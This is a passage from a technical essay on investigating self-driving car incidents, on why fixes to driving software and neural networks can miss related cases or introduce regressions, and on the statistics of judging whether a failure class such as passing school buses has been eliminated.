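Varying the scene still treats the incident as a problem with the car's driving. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for examining the controls around the part that failed. Investigators start with the rule that should have prevented the accident, then map everyone and everything responsible for enforcing it, from the software to managers and regulators. They ask what each was supposed to do, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affect several controls, such as poor communication.

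The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash show why this wider view is useful, although the agency didn't use CAST. The operator was supposed to stop the car if the software failed. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and her phone account was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It rarely checked the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed hers. It also had no dedicated safety manager.

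After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Replaying the crash with better software couldn't have revealed the need for these changes. They could also help with software faults that have nothing to do with pedestrians.

CAST would be just as useful for investigating the wrong answer that a Waymo remote assistant gave on 12 January 2026. Cars must not pass a school bus with active signals. An investigator would ask what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer and whether "I can't tell" was an option. The investigator would also ask why a single answer could override two extended stop arms, and whether managers check a sample of agents' answers against the recordings. If nobody checks, a wrong answer is discovered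 only when a bus camera or a passer-by records the result.

Each answer suggests a different change, and some of the changes would apply well beyond school buses. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any reply that lets a car proceed where the law may require it to wait. This rule would also cover police officers' signals and fire scenes. But it would double the number of replies needed in those cases, and Waymo's remote staff already couldn't keep up with requests during San Francisco's power cut.

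## Why can a correction miss similar cases or cause new failures?

An operator can diagnose an incident correctly, test the fix on hundreds of varied scenes and still release a change that misses similar cases or breaks something else. Programmers had this problem long before self-driving cars, and researchers have measured how often it happens. Those measurements are a good place to start because much of a driving system is ordinary code. Neural networks add another difficulty because engineers have to retrain them instead of editing a faulty line.

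### Repairs that were themselves wrong

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), sampled repairs for post-release bugs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix, and 39 per cent of those repairs were wrong. In 27 per cent of the incorrect repairs, the developer had never touched the files involved, so an operator has reason to assign even an urgent hotfix to someone who knows the code.

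*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which fixing one regression accidentally introduces a second, and fixing the second may introduce a third.

Other repairs are correct but incomplete. In the open-source projects Eclipse JDT, Eclipse SWT and Mozilla, developers changed the code more than once for 22 to 33 per cent of bugs. They sometimes split a repair on purpose, so not all of these were failed attempts. But few of the later changes resembled the first, so searching the program for copies of the faulty code would rarely have found what was missing. Searching connected code would have worked better, since about two thirds of the additional files were directly linked to the site of the first repair, for example by a function call.

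Security researchers have good records of incomplete repairs because attackers go looking for them. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, examined 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Attackers had used all 18 in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that somebody had already patched. The earlier patches had failed in several ways:

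- In Windows and Chromium, two patches blocked the route that the known attack took but left the underlying fault, which attackers then reached by another route.
- In iOS, a patch checked that a size was below a maximum but didn't check for a minimum.
- In WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, a later change undid the patch. Developers fixed the flaw in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022, as Stone (2022) explained in a separate post.

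In the whole of 2022, 17 of the 41 zero-days were variants of known flaws, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. The count includes only successful attacks and leaves out all the patches that held, so it doesn't mean that 40 per cent of patches fail. Attackers also search for gaps near a known flaw, whereas a fleet meets variants of a driving fault only by chance, though one that drives millions of miles a week will still meet some.

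Waymo's school-bus hotfix resembles the Windows and Chromium patches. It corrected one cause of vehicles passing a stopped bus but seems to have left other causes unfixed.

### Bugs in two open driving systems

Waymo and Tesla keep their driving code secret, but Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are open-source driving systems with public repair histories. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 repairs made to these two systems up to November 2023.

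The most common kind of repair, at 22.9 per cent, improved how the system plans a path. Another 13.6 per cent corrected how data passed from one part of the program to another. Concurrency repairs, which programmers often got wrong in operating systems, made up only 0.3 per cent. That figure may understate how common they are, because Chen and colleagues included only repairs that changed a single file, and a concurrency repair may well need changes to several.

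A programmer fixed one fault in Autoware by changing one name in one line of code. The program was supposed to discard data from the car's perception software when that data was too old. Instead, it kept the outdated data and discarded data from an external source. After a fix like this in ordinary code, the programmer can search for every other place that makes the same check, and can usually work out which other behaviour the change affects.

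In 147 cases, developers added a condition to handle a special or extreme situation. This is often the right repair, but it can also fix only the reported problem. For example, if a car stops too close to a lorry's raised tail lift, a programmer might add the condition "if the vehicle ahead is a lorry, stop two metres further back", but the car would still stop too close to a van with a raised tail lift.

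Chen and colleagues say some categories of bug recur and are hard to eliminate. However, they counted the kinds of repair that developers made and didn't track whether each repair lasted, so their figures can't be compared with the failure rates from operating systems.

### When no single line is wrong

A neural network turns its input into a score by multiplying it by numbers called weights and adding the results. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the examples. The network uses the same weights for every input, so changing them to correct one case can alter the scores of many others.

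A toy version of the half-hidden stop sign case uses two weights. The software measures how red an object is and how much of an octagon's outline is visible, each from 0 to 1. It multiplies redness by 1 and outline by 3, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is at least 3. In the table, the two numbers after each version are its weights for redness and outline.

| Object | Redness | Outline | Old version (1, 3) | Retraining A (2, 3) | Retraining B (1, 4) |
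|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 1 | 1 | 4.0, detected | 5.0, detected | 5.0, detected |
| Half-hidden stop sign | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5, missed | 3.5, detected | 3.0, detected |
| Red shop awning | 1 | 0.4 | 2.2, ignored | 3.2, mistaken for a sign | 2.6, ignored |

Two ways of retraining a car could both repair a failure involving stop signs, but one could also make the car brake for awnings. If the training pictures include no awnings, nothing in the training favours the version that doesn't brake for them, and both versions would pass a test on stop signs alone.

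B can also fail. A badly faded sign with a redness of 0.2 and an outline of 0.6 scores 2.6, so the car still misses it. The retraining moved the boundary between signs and other objects far enough to include one half-hidden sign, but not every sign that a driver would recognise.

A real network has millions of weights or more, so its engineers can't draw the boundary or list which cases have moved across it. They have to run the new version on many examples and compare its results with the old version's.

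### The failures hidden in a better average

Suppose an operator tests two versions of its software on the same 100,000 scenarios. The old version fails 1,000 and the new one fails 800. The new version may have fixed 200 failures and caused none, or it may have fixed 500 and caused 300, since the 500 remaining failures and the 300 new ones also total 800. In the most extreme case, it fixed all 1,000 failures but fails 800 scenarios that the old version passed.

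*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips. With 300 newly broken scenarios out of 100,000 tested, the rate is 0.3 per cent.

They also compare this rate with the rate expected by chance. The old version passed 99 per cent of the scenarios, so if the two versions' failures were unrelated, about 792 of the new version's 800 failures would be on scenarios that the old one passed. The actual number is 300, or 38 per cent of that, so the new version has kept much of the old one's behaviour but lost some of it.

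Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, occur even when the new model isn't meant to be better. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2 per cent of the images and correct errors on as many. Replacing a much older design with a far more accurate one still introduced errors on about 3 per cent.

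These figures come from sorting photographs into categories, which the networks got wrong more than a fifth of the time. A driving system fails far less often and combines many frames before it acts, so its rates should be much lower. In both cases, though, the total number of failures can't show whether a release broke something that used to work.

An update can cause negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *ELODI* (2022) reports that the new model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence, so engineers can't find them all by looking for low confidence. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can also make a network more fragile, so that it misjudges altered inputs that the old one handled. Replaying the original recording wouldn't reveal that kind of loss.

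Counting repaired and broken scenarios also gives each one equal weight. If the 500 repaired scenarios involve needless braking on empty roads and the 300 broken ones involve school buses, the release is worse even though it fails in fewer scenarios.

### Removing one misleading cue can strengthen another

A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If most training pictures of buses with their stop arms out also show children, the network may learn to rely partly on the presence of children. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and it works only as long as it coincides with the right answer.

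Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of pictures with two shortcuts to see what happens when engineers remove one. They trained networks to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the city cars had a city background, and 95 per cent had a city object, such as a fire hydrant, next to them. Country cars had country backgrounds and objects in the same proportions. Both cues matched the car in about 90 per cent of the pictures, so a network could do well without using the car itself. Many existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts made networks rely less on one cue but more on the other.

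Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the test pictures, the accuracy of one common network fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation for the trade between cues. It analyses a simplified model in which each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the right answer and subtracts when it disagrees. The answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose a car has to recognise that a school bus has its stop arm out. The arm and lights are worth 2 points, stopped traffic nearby 3, and children on the pavement 1.5. The arm is out in every row of the table.

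| Situation | All cues in use | After removing the children cue | After removing the traffic cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children present, traffic stopped | 6.5, waits | 5, waits | 3.5, waits |
| Children present, traffic moving | 0.5, waits | −1, drives on | 3.5, waits |
| No children, traffic stopped | 3.5, waits | 5, waits | 0.5, waits |
| No children, traffic moving | −2.5, drives on | −1, drives on | 0.5, waits |

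Children are a misleading cue for whether to wait, since a bus can have its arm out when none are in sight, so it makes sense to have the car ignore them. But after this correction, the car drives past a bus that it used to wait for. The children cue had been offsetting the misleading effect of moving traffic, and nobody knew that the car relied on it. If the engineers instead remove the traffic cue, which is stronger, the car waits in all four situations even though it still uses the children cue.

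The same analysis gives some grounds for optimism, because in Alavi's model the car's worst score never falls as engineers remove more cues, although its scores in individual situations can. After the first correction, the car's score with no children and moving traffic rises from −2.5 to −1, an improvement that would not show up in a count of failures.

Alavi's single-author preprint is about a very simple model, so we can't use it to predict how a driving system will behave. But Alavi also found the predicted pattern of gains and losses in image-recognition networks. The losses also depend on how thoroughly engineers remove a cue. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples in simulations, 35 per cent of the predicted losses occurred.

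One way to remove a cue is to edit it out of the training pictures but keep the label, for example by deleting the children from a picture still labeled "wait". An edit that changes too much can cause a new fault. If the editing software also deletes the stop arm, the network learns to wait for a bus with its arm in. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, Alavi found that one such mistake among 1,000 training points was enough to make the model fail completely in the worst situation. A standard technique that keeps the model's weights small made training more tolerant of such mistakes. Operators that use AI to vary real scenes, as Waymo does, therefore need a reliable way to check that each edit leaves the important details unchanged.

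Engineers also have to know about a cue before they can remove it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to use unknown ones, and that the usual tests check only for the known ones. Li and colleagues proposed a method that handles several shortcuts together, but engineers must specify the types in advance. *MiMu* (2025) also targets several shortcuts, but aims to reduce their influence rather than eliminate it.

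### Misleading cues in driving models

Many newer driving systems use an end-to-end model, a single trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path. Engineers often train it to imitate recorded human driving. The recordings show what the driver did but not why, so if drivers often braked near a particular building because of a junction behind it, the model can learn to slow down for the building.

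Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked for such cues in SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that other researchers had trained. They removed one detected object at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. They used the object's position, speed and type to judge whether it could physically affect the car. On average, removing a relevant object changed the path 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. But in individual moments, removing the most influential irrelevant object changed the path as much as removing a relevant one.

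Guo and colleagues then hid the irrelevant objects from the planner while it was running, without retraining it. This changed its scores on the standard tests by less than 0.1 metres. Those tests mainly measure how far the planned path is from the human driver's, so an operator that relied on them would not have noticed the misleading cues or their removal.

The car's own movement is a particularly strong cue. A car travelling straight at 30 mph will usually still be doing so a second later, so a model can predict most recorded driving using little information about the road. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the camera input from such planners barely changed their scores. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tries to prevent this reliance on movement by processing the scene and the car's movement separately before combining them. *CausalVAD* (2026) instead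 retrains the planner to separate causes from things that merely occur together.

Some developers have added language models, hoping that a system that can describe a scene will also reason about it. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether the resulting improvements come from reasoning about causes or from new shortcuts in the language.

These papers show that driving models use misleading cues and that engineers can reduce the effect of some. They don't settle whether weakening one cue strengthens another in a driving model, as it did in the car pictures, and nobody appears to have tested this directly in published work. Researchers could do so with Guo and colleagues' method, by measuring the influence of every object before and after an operator retrains its planner.

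### Tests that every release must pass

The simplest protection against a returning fault is a permanent regression test, which engineers run on every new release. Stone recommends such tests for security flaws, and one might have caught the Safari flaw when it returned in 2016, six years before attackers were found using it.

A passed test, like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, covers only one software version and one input. If the code always gives the same output for the same input, the test guarantees that this version will pass again on that input, but the guarantee can become less useful over time. For example, Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have different sensors from its fifth, so a recording from an older car may need conversion before the newer system can use it, and the conversion may remove whatever made the scene difficult.

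Operators also have to decide when a failed test should block a release. A release that repairs 500 scenarios and breaks 300 would fail 300 regression tests if all 100,000 scenarios were in the set. An operator that refused every such release might never improve its software, but accepting them all would mean the tests gave little protection. A sensible compromise is to block any release that fails a test on a shorter list of scenarios, such as stopped school buses and people under the car, and to judge other failures by their number and severity.

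### Training that penalises negative flips

Engineers can also discourage new failures during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty whenever the new model's output differs from the old one's, and makes the penalty larger on examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

ordinary error + λ × (α + β × *c*) × difference between the two models' outputs

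Here *c* is 1 if the old model was right on that example and 0 if it was wrong. Engineers choose λ, α and β to set how strongly the new model should follow the old one, and how much more strongly it should do so on examples the old one got right.

In one comparison, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced it further, to 1.70 per cent, but required about 15 times as many weights, which would mean a lot of computation for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. Giving more weight to the examples that the old model got right worked much less well, and on a second set of pictures it increased the rate.

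None of these methods guarantees how the model will behave in a particular case. The penalty also preserves answers that were right for the wrong reason. If the old model waited behind a school bus only because other traffic had stopped, the penalty favors a new model that also waits, and the new model may keep relying on the misleading cue that engineers want to remove.

### Proving a repair over a range of inputs

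A stronger approach is provable repair. Engineers define a range of inputs and the output they require, and an algorithm changes the neural network's weights until it can prove that every input in the range gives that output. In principle, the proof covers infinitely many cases, whereas a test covers one.

In the toy stop-sign detector, engineers could require a detection for every object with a redness from 0.8 to 1 and an outline from 0.4 to 0.6. Both weights are positive, so an object with a redness of 0.8 and an outline of 0.4 has the lowest score in that range. Under retraining A, its score is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.8, which is below the 3 needed for a detection. Raising the outline weight to 3.5 brings the score to exactly 3, so the detector will report a sign for every object in the range.

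The red awning, with a redness of 1 and an outline of 0.4, is also in the range. The proof is correct, and it guarantees that the car will mistake the awning for a stop sign. A sign with an outline of 0.3 and a redness of 0.8 is outside the range and scores 2.65, so the car still misses it.

Real cameras make the range much harder to define. A picture has millions of brightness values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a half-hidden stop sign. Engineers can define simpler ranges, such as all versions of one recorded picture with slightly different brightness. A proof over such a range is useful but covers only a tiny part of the failure class. It also applies only to the weights it was computed for, so engineers have to repeat it after each retraining.

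### Fixed rules around a learned planner

An operator can leave the network as it is and check its output against fixed rules. For example, a separate program can reject any path the network proposes that would pass a school bus with its stop arm out. If the programmers wrote the rule correctly, later retraining of the network cannot make the car pass the bus again, as long as the car recognises the arm.

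As with Waymo's correction to its priorities, the guarantee holds only if the vehicle recognizes the situation. Even then, the rule can still be wrong, as when a police officer directs traffic past a broken-down school bus whose stop arm is stuck out. Each exception that programmers add for such cases could introduce the kind of mistake that Yin and colleagues counted.

A protective rule can even introduce a fault. Guo and colleagues' software never hides an object from the planner if the object scores highly enough on physical relevance. But that score depends partly on how confident the perception software is that it has detected something, so a pedestrian in the road detected with only 10 per cent confidence could score low. If the planner was reacting strongly to that pedestrian, the correction might then hide the person from it. Guo and colleagues give more weight to pedestrians and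 cyclists, which should reduce this risk.

### Are end-to-end models easier or harder to repair?

A single trained model might be easier to repair than a modular system because it would have fewer connections between modules where faults can occur. In a modular system, perception, prediction and planning are separate programs, and a small error in one can grow as it passes through the others. In Apollo and Autoware, about a fifth of the repairs concerned data passing through the program or modules working together.

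Information can be lost between modules, as it was in Uber's crash in Tempe, where the tracking software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her classification changed. An end-to-end model doesn't have to choose a label before it predicts movement, so it could in principle have used those positions throughout. Engineers could also retrain such a model on the whole scene without first finding which module was at fault, which helps when several modules each contributed a little.

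A learned driving network may be harder to repair because it has fewer parts that engineers can change directly. Waymo could change the ranking of two goals in its planning software, and Tesla could switch off the function that rolled through stop signs, because both were identifiable parts of the program. If a network has learned to roll through stop signs by imitating human drivers, there is no separate function to switch off. Engineers have to retrain it, which can affect behaviour at traffic lights, roundabouts and railway crossings. They then need a much larger set of tests to show that nothing else has changed.

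Failures are also harder to diagnose when a model produces only a path, because investigators have to guess the cause from its behaviour. A modular system records, for example, that it classified an object as a bicycle and expected it to stay still, so investigators can see whether the classification or the prediction was wrong. Uber's software kept such a record, which let the NTSB reconstruct the Tempe crash to the tenth of a second.

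In practice, the contrast between modular and end-to-end systems is less sharp. Modular systems also contain neural networks, and retraining their perception software can cause negative flips (new errors on cases the old version handled correctly) that affect everything downstream. After Waymo's August 2025 release, a new prediction method led cars to drive on past school buses, which shows that using separate modules doesn't confine a fault to the module that changed. Many end-to-end planners also still produce an intermediate list of detected objects, which Guo and colleagues' method depends on.

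End-to-end models probably make it easier to improve driving across many situations at once, but harder to remove one known behaviour without disturbing others. After a serious incident, an operator most urgently needs to remove the behaviour involved. It could use a separate set of fixed rules to prevent the few behaviours that must never return, and let the model handle the rest. Those rules should use a different detector from the planner's. Otherwise, if the shared detector misses a school bus's stop arm, both the planner and the rules may fail to stop the car.

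## How much driving would show that a failure class is gone?

The clearest evidence that a fix worked is that the failure stops happening. The rarer the failure was before the fix, the longer the cars have to drive without it. A week without the failure is strong evidence if it used to happen every day, but almost no evidence if it happened once a year.

### Two quiet weeks in Austin

Statisticians often describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average rate is λ (lambda) failures a week, each of m equal, short intervals in the week has a λ/m chance of a failure. Because failures are independent, the chance of a week with no failures is (1 − λ/m)^m. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The chance of no failures in t weeks is e^(−λt).

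FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, or about 1.5 illegal passes a week. At that rate, a week without violations has a 22 per cent chance even if nothing has changed, so one such week proves little. The chance falls to e^(−1.5 × 2), or 5 per cent, for two such weeks in a row, and to about 1 in 400 for four, when it would be hard to believe that the cars were behaving as before.

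Weeks without a failure are weaker evidence of a fix when failures come in clusters. Waymo's thirteen entries into freeway construction zones in spring 2026 happened on only three days. If the Austin violations had come in clusters of three, there would have been one cluster every two weeks on average, and a 37 per cent chance of two weeks with no violations.

The rate also changes when schools close or the operator adds cars. It is therefore better to count encounters than weeks.

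### The rule of three

Say that a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in a fraction p of its encounters. The chance that the fleet handles n encounters in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

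Under the rule of three, zero failures in n encounters means the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. For example, 3,000 encounters without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

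The rule also produces a well-known estimate from the research organisation RAND. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Certified Control* (2021), which cites the estimate, rounds the human rate to one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, the rule gives three times 100 million, or 300 million miles. RAND's figure is smaller because the human rate is slightly above one death per 100 million miles.

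Evidence about a single failure class can build up much faster, because it doesn't require waiting for a death. Waymo claims "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, one week nationwide without an illegal pass would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 encounters. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean three illegal passes a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without an illegal pass, or 100 school weeks, more than two and a half school years.

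### Removed, or only reduced?

A fix that greatly reduces violations without eliminating them can also produce weeks with none. Suppose we start with even odds that a fix is complete or that it has only cut the Austin rate by 90 per cent, from 1.5 to 0.15 violations a week. Ten weeks then pass without a violation.

If the fix is complete, ten quiet weeks are certain. If it is only a 90 per cent reduction, their chance is e^(−0.15 × 10), or 0.22. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, combines these with the starting odds:

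(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.22) = 0.5 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.82

So ten weeks without a recurrence raise the probability of a complete fix only from 50 to about 82 per cent. That figure depends heavily on how well the incomplete fix would work.

| If the fix is incomplete, the rate is | Probability of a complete fix after ten quiet weeks | Quiet weeks needed to reach 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1.5 a week | Over 99.9 per cent | 2 |
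| Down 90 per cent, 0.15 a week | 82 per cent | 20 |
| Down 99 per cent, 0.015 a week | 54 per cent | 196 |
| Down 99.9 per cent, 0.0015 a week | 50 per cent | Almost 2,000 |

For a fleet of this size, the difference matters least in the cases that are hardest to tell apart. A 99 per cent reduction would leave about one violation in Austin every 67 school weeks.

Austin went ten weeks without a reported incident between those of 14 January and 25 March 2026. At the old rate, the chance of this was about 1 in 3 million, so the rate had almost certainly fallen. The incidents in December and January had already ruled out a complete fix, but someone who started counting on 15 January might have been fairly confident by late March that the problem was over.

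One confirmed violation by an updated car outweighs any number of quiet weeks, because a complete fix would have left no chance of it.

It also matters how confident engineers were in the fix at the start, and that confidence has to come from something other than the weeks without a failure. Tesla switched off the function that rolled through stop signs, so an engineer could reasonably have been 99 per cent sure from the start that it would not act again. Nobody could be as sure about a retrained network. Strigini and Povyakalo explain why this initial confidence is valuable in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). If there is an 80 per cent chance that the software has no fault of a certain kind, there is at least an 80 per cent chance that such a fault will never cause a failure, however long the software runs.

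An operator's past fixes can also suggest a starting probability. Of five Waymo recall repairs, those for the towed pickup and the utility pole have had no known repeat. After the other three, cars still hit chains, passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. That record would suggest starting at 40 per cent, and ten weeks without a repeat would then raise the probability to 75 per cent. Five fixes are too few for a reliable estimate, but starting at 50 per cent doesn't look pessimistic.

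### What "most incidents came after the remedy" can mean

According to NHTSA, most of the school-bus incidents happened after the remedy, so the failure class had not gone. To tell whether the failures became rarer, we have to adjust for the growth of the fleet and the different lengths of the periods before and after the remedy.

The faulty release reached most of the fleet about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after the remedy was complete. The time between the remedy and the query included perhaps 36 school weeks, not counting holidays. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and the recall two months later covered 3,067.

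If Waymo averaged 2,500 cars before the remedy and 3,500 after it, the fleet accumulated 22,500 car-weeks before and 126,000 after, or 5.6 times as many. If the failure rate had not changed, we would expect about 85 per cent of the incidents to come after the remedy.

| Share of incidents after the remedy | What happened to the rate per car-week |
|---|---|
| 55 per cent | Fell by 78 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Fell by 58 per cent |
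| 85 per cent | Stayed the same |
| 95 per cent | More than tripled |

All four shares are "a majority". NHTSA hasn't published the real one, and its summary marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

The table could also overstate how well the fix worked. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo about incidents from the previous three years. If the agency's count goes back that far, the earlier period included much more than nine weeks of driving, and the same majority would reflect worse on the fix. On the other hand, publicity may have led more people to look for violations in the later period. The Austin district found the problem only because the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

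Atlanta's count shows less sign of improvement than Austin's. The city's schools had recorded six violations by 11 November 2025. By late January the total was nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Three violations in eleven weeks is no slower a rate than six in the previous half-year, which included a summer holiday. But the numbers are tiny, and some of the three may have happened before 11 November and been found later.

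### What "no citations since March" can mean

About 33 weeks passed between the 25 March incident and Waymo's statement to Reuters in November 2026. If Austin's school year ran from mid-August to the end of May, only about 21 of them were school weeks.

Between the completed remedy and 25 March, Austin had roughly one violation every three weeks. At that rate, the chance of 21 school weeks without a violation would be about 1 in 1,000, so the cars had probably improved again, provided they were meeting as many buses. At 0.15 violations a week, the 90 per cent reduction, the chance would be 4 per cent. Including the summer, for 33 weeks in all, would lower that to 0.7 per cent and make the evidence look six times stronger than it was. With a 99 per cent reduction, the chance of 21 school weeks without a violation would be 73 per cent, so a reduction of that size remains possible.

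Even in Austin, where every school bus has a camera, Waymo receives a citation only after the camera system flags a possible violation, staff at the contractor BusPatrol review the footage, and the district's police decide to send one (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Bot Mutiny noticed that NHTSA's summary of the query lists only eight citations from the district, which had already documented 19 violations by November 2025.

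Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin district's police, said its bus drivers had not reported any of Waymo's violations. If a district without cameras relies on its drivers and learns of one violation in 20, then 21 weeks without a reported violation there provide about as much evidence that the failure is gone as one such week in Austin.

Waymo could settle most of this with figures that it probably has:

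- its encounters with school buses that had their signals on, by week, city and software release
- every illegal pass it knows of, however it found out, with the release the car was running
- how many of the passes recorded by Austin's cameras its own monitoring had also caught.

The last figure would show how far to trust Waymo's count in cities without cameras. If Waymo's monitoring independently caught 15 of 20 passes in Austin, it probably misses about a quarter of them in other cities too.

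In December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for part of the data needed to compare incident rates before and after the remedy. Waymo had to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which software version was running at each incident. But the agency asked for only one total of encounters per car, up to the date of the request, sixteen days after the remedy. Comparing the rates requires encounter counts split by date or software release.

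The figures also need to distinguish between kinds of mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records of when software failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In one example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The overall error rate is only 4 in 50,000, but if just 1,000 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed 1 in 500 of the cases it was there to catch.

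### Starting again with every release

All these calculations assume the cars keep running the same software. An operator that records 3,000 school-bus encounters a week and installs a new release every six weeks collects 18,000 encounters per release. If it counts only the current release, it can never claim a rate below 1 in 6,000. The 300,000 encounters needed for 1 in 100,000 would be spread over about 17 releases.

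In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little can be predicted from a record without failures. They considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who starts without strong beliefs should give software that has run for some time without failing only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After s weeks without a failure, the chance of another t weeks without one is s ÷ (s + t). Even this estimate assumes that the software and its use stay the same.

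Discarding all earlier evidence seems excessive when a release changes only a few things. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have since worked on conservative Bayesian inference. In this method, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the driving record.

One such belief is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a car that drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. The change in daylight affects how often the car meets dangerous scenarios, so its autumn and winter record doesn't transfer directly. But an assessor may have good reason to think the car is no more likely to fail in any given scenario than before. The earlier record then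 counts towards the later claim, and the operator needs less new driving.

The same belief can link two releases, but someone has to justify it each time. If we are 95 per cent sure at each of ten releases that the new version is no worse around school buses, and the errors are independent, the chance that we are right all ten times is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Waymo's August 2025 release, which accidentally made its cars worse around school buses, is a reason for caution.

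Some parts of a system change less than others. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, can work without machine learning. Engineers can then verify it by conventional methods and combine that evidence with the road tests. Evidence about a fixed rule against passing school buses would remain valid each time the planner was retrained, if the operator did not change the rule or its detector.

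Road tests alone may never be enough to show that the rarest failures are gone. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that showing that a fatality rate is as low as intended might take more failure-free driving than is feasible.

Bishop and his colleagues ask only whether the cars will get through the next stretch of driving safely. Salako and Muhammad summarise the group's approach, called confidence bootstrapping. An operator starts with a small deployment to limit the harm if its confidence is misplaced. Each safe period supports a forecast for the next, and the operator expands the deployment as the forecasts improve.

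Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has gone 20 weeks without a failure of this type has a 20 ÷ 22, or 91 per cent, chance of going two more. If the operator doubles its fleet, those two weeks will contain as many encounters as four did before, and the chance falls to 20 ÷ 24, or 83 per cent.

### Many rare causes

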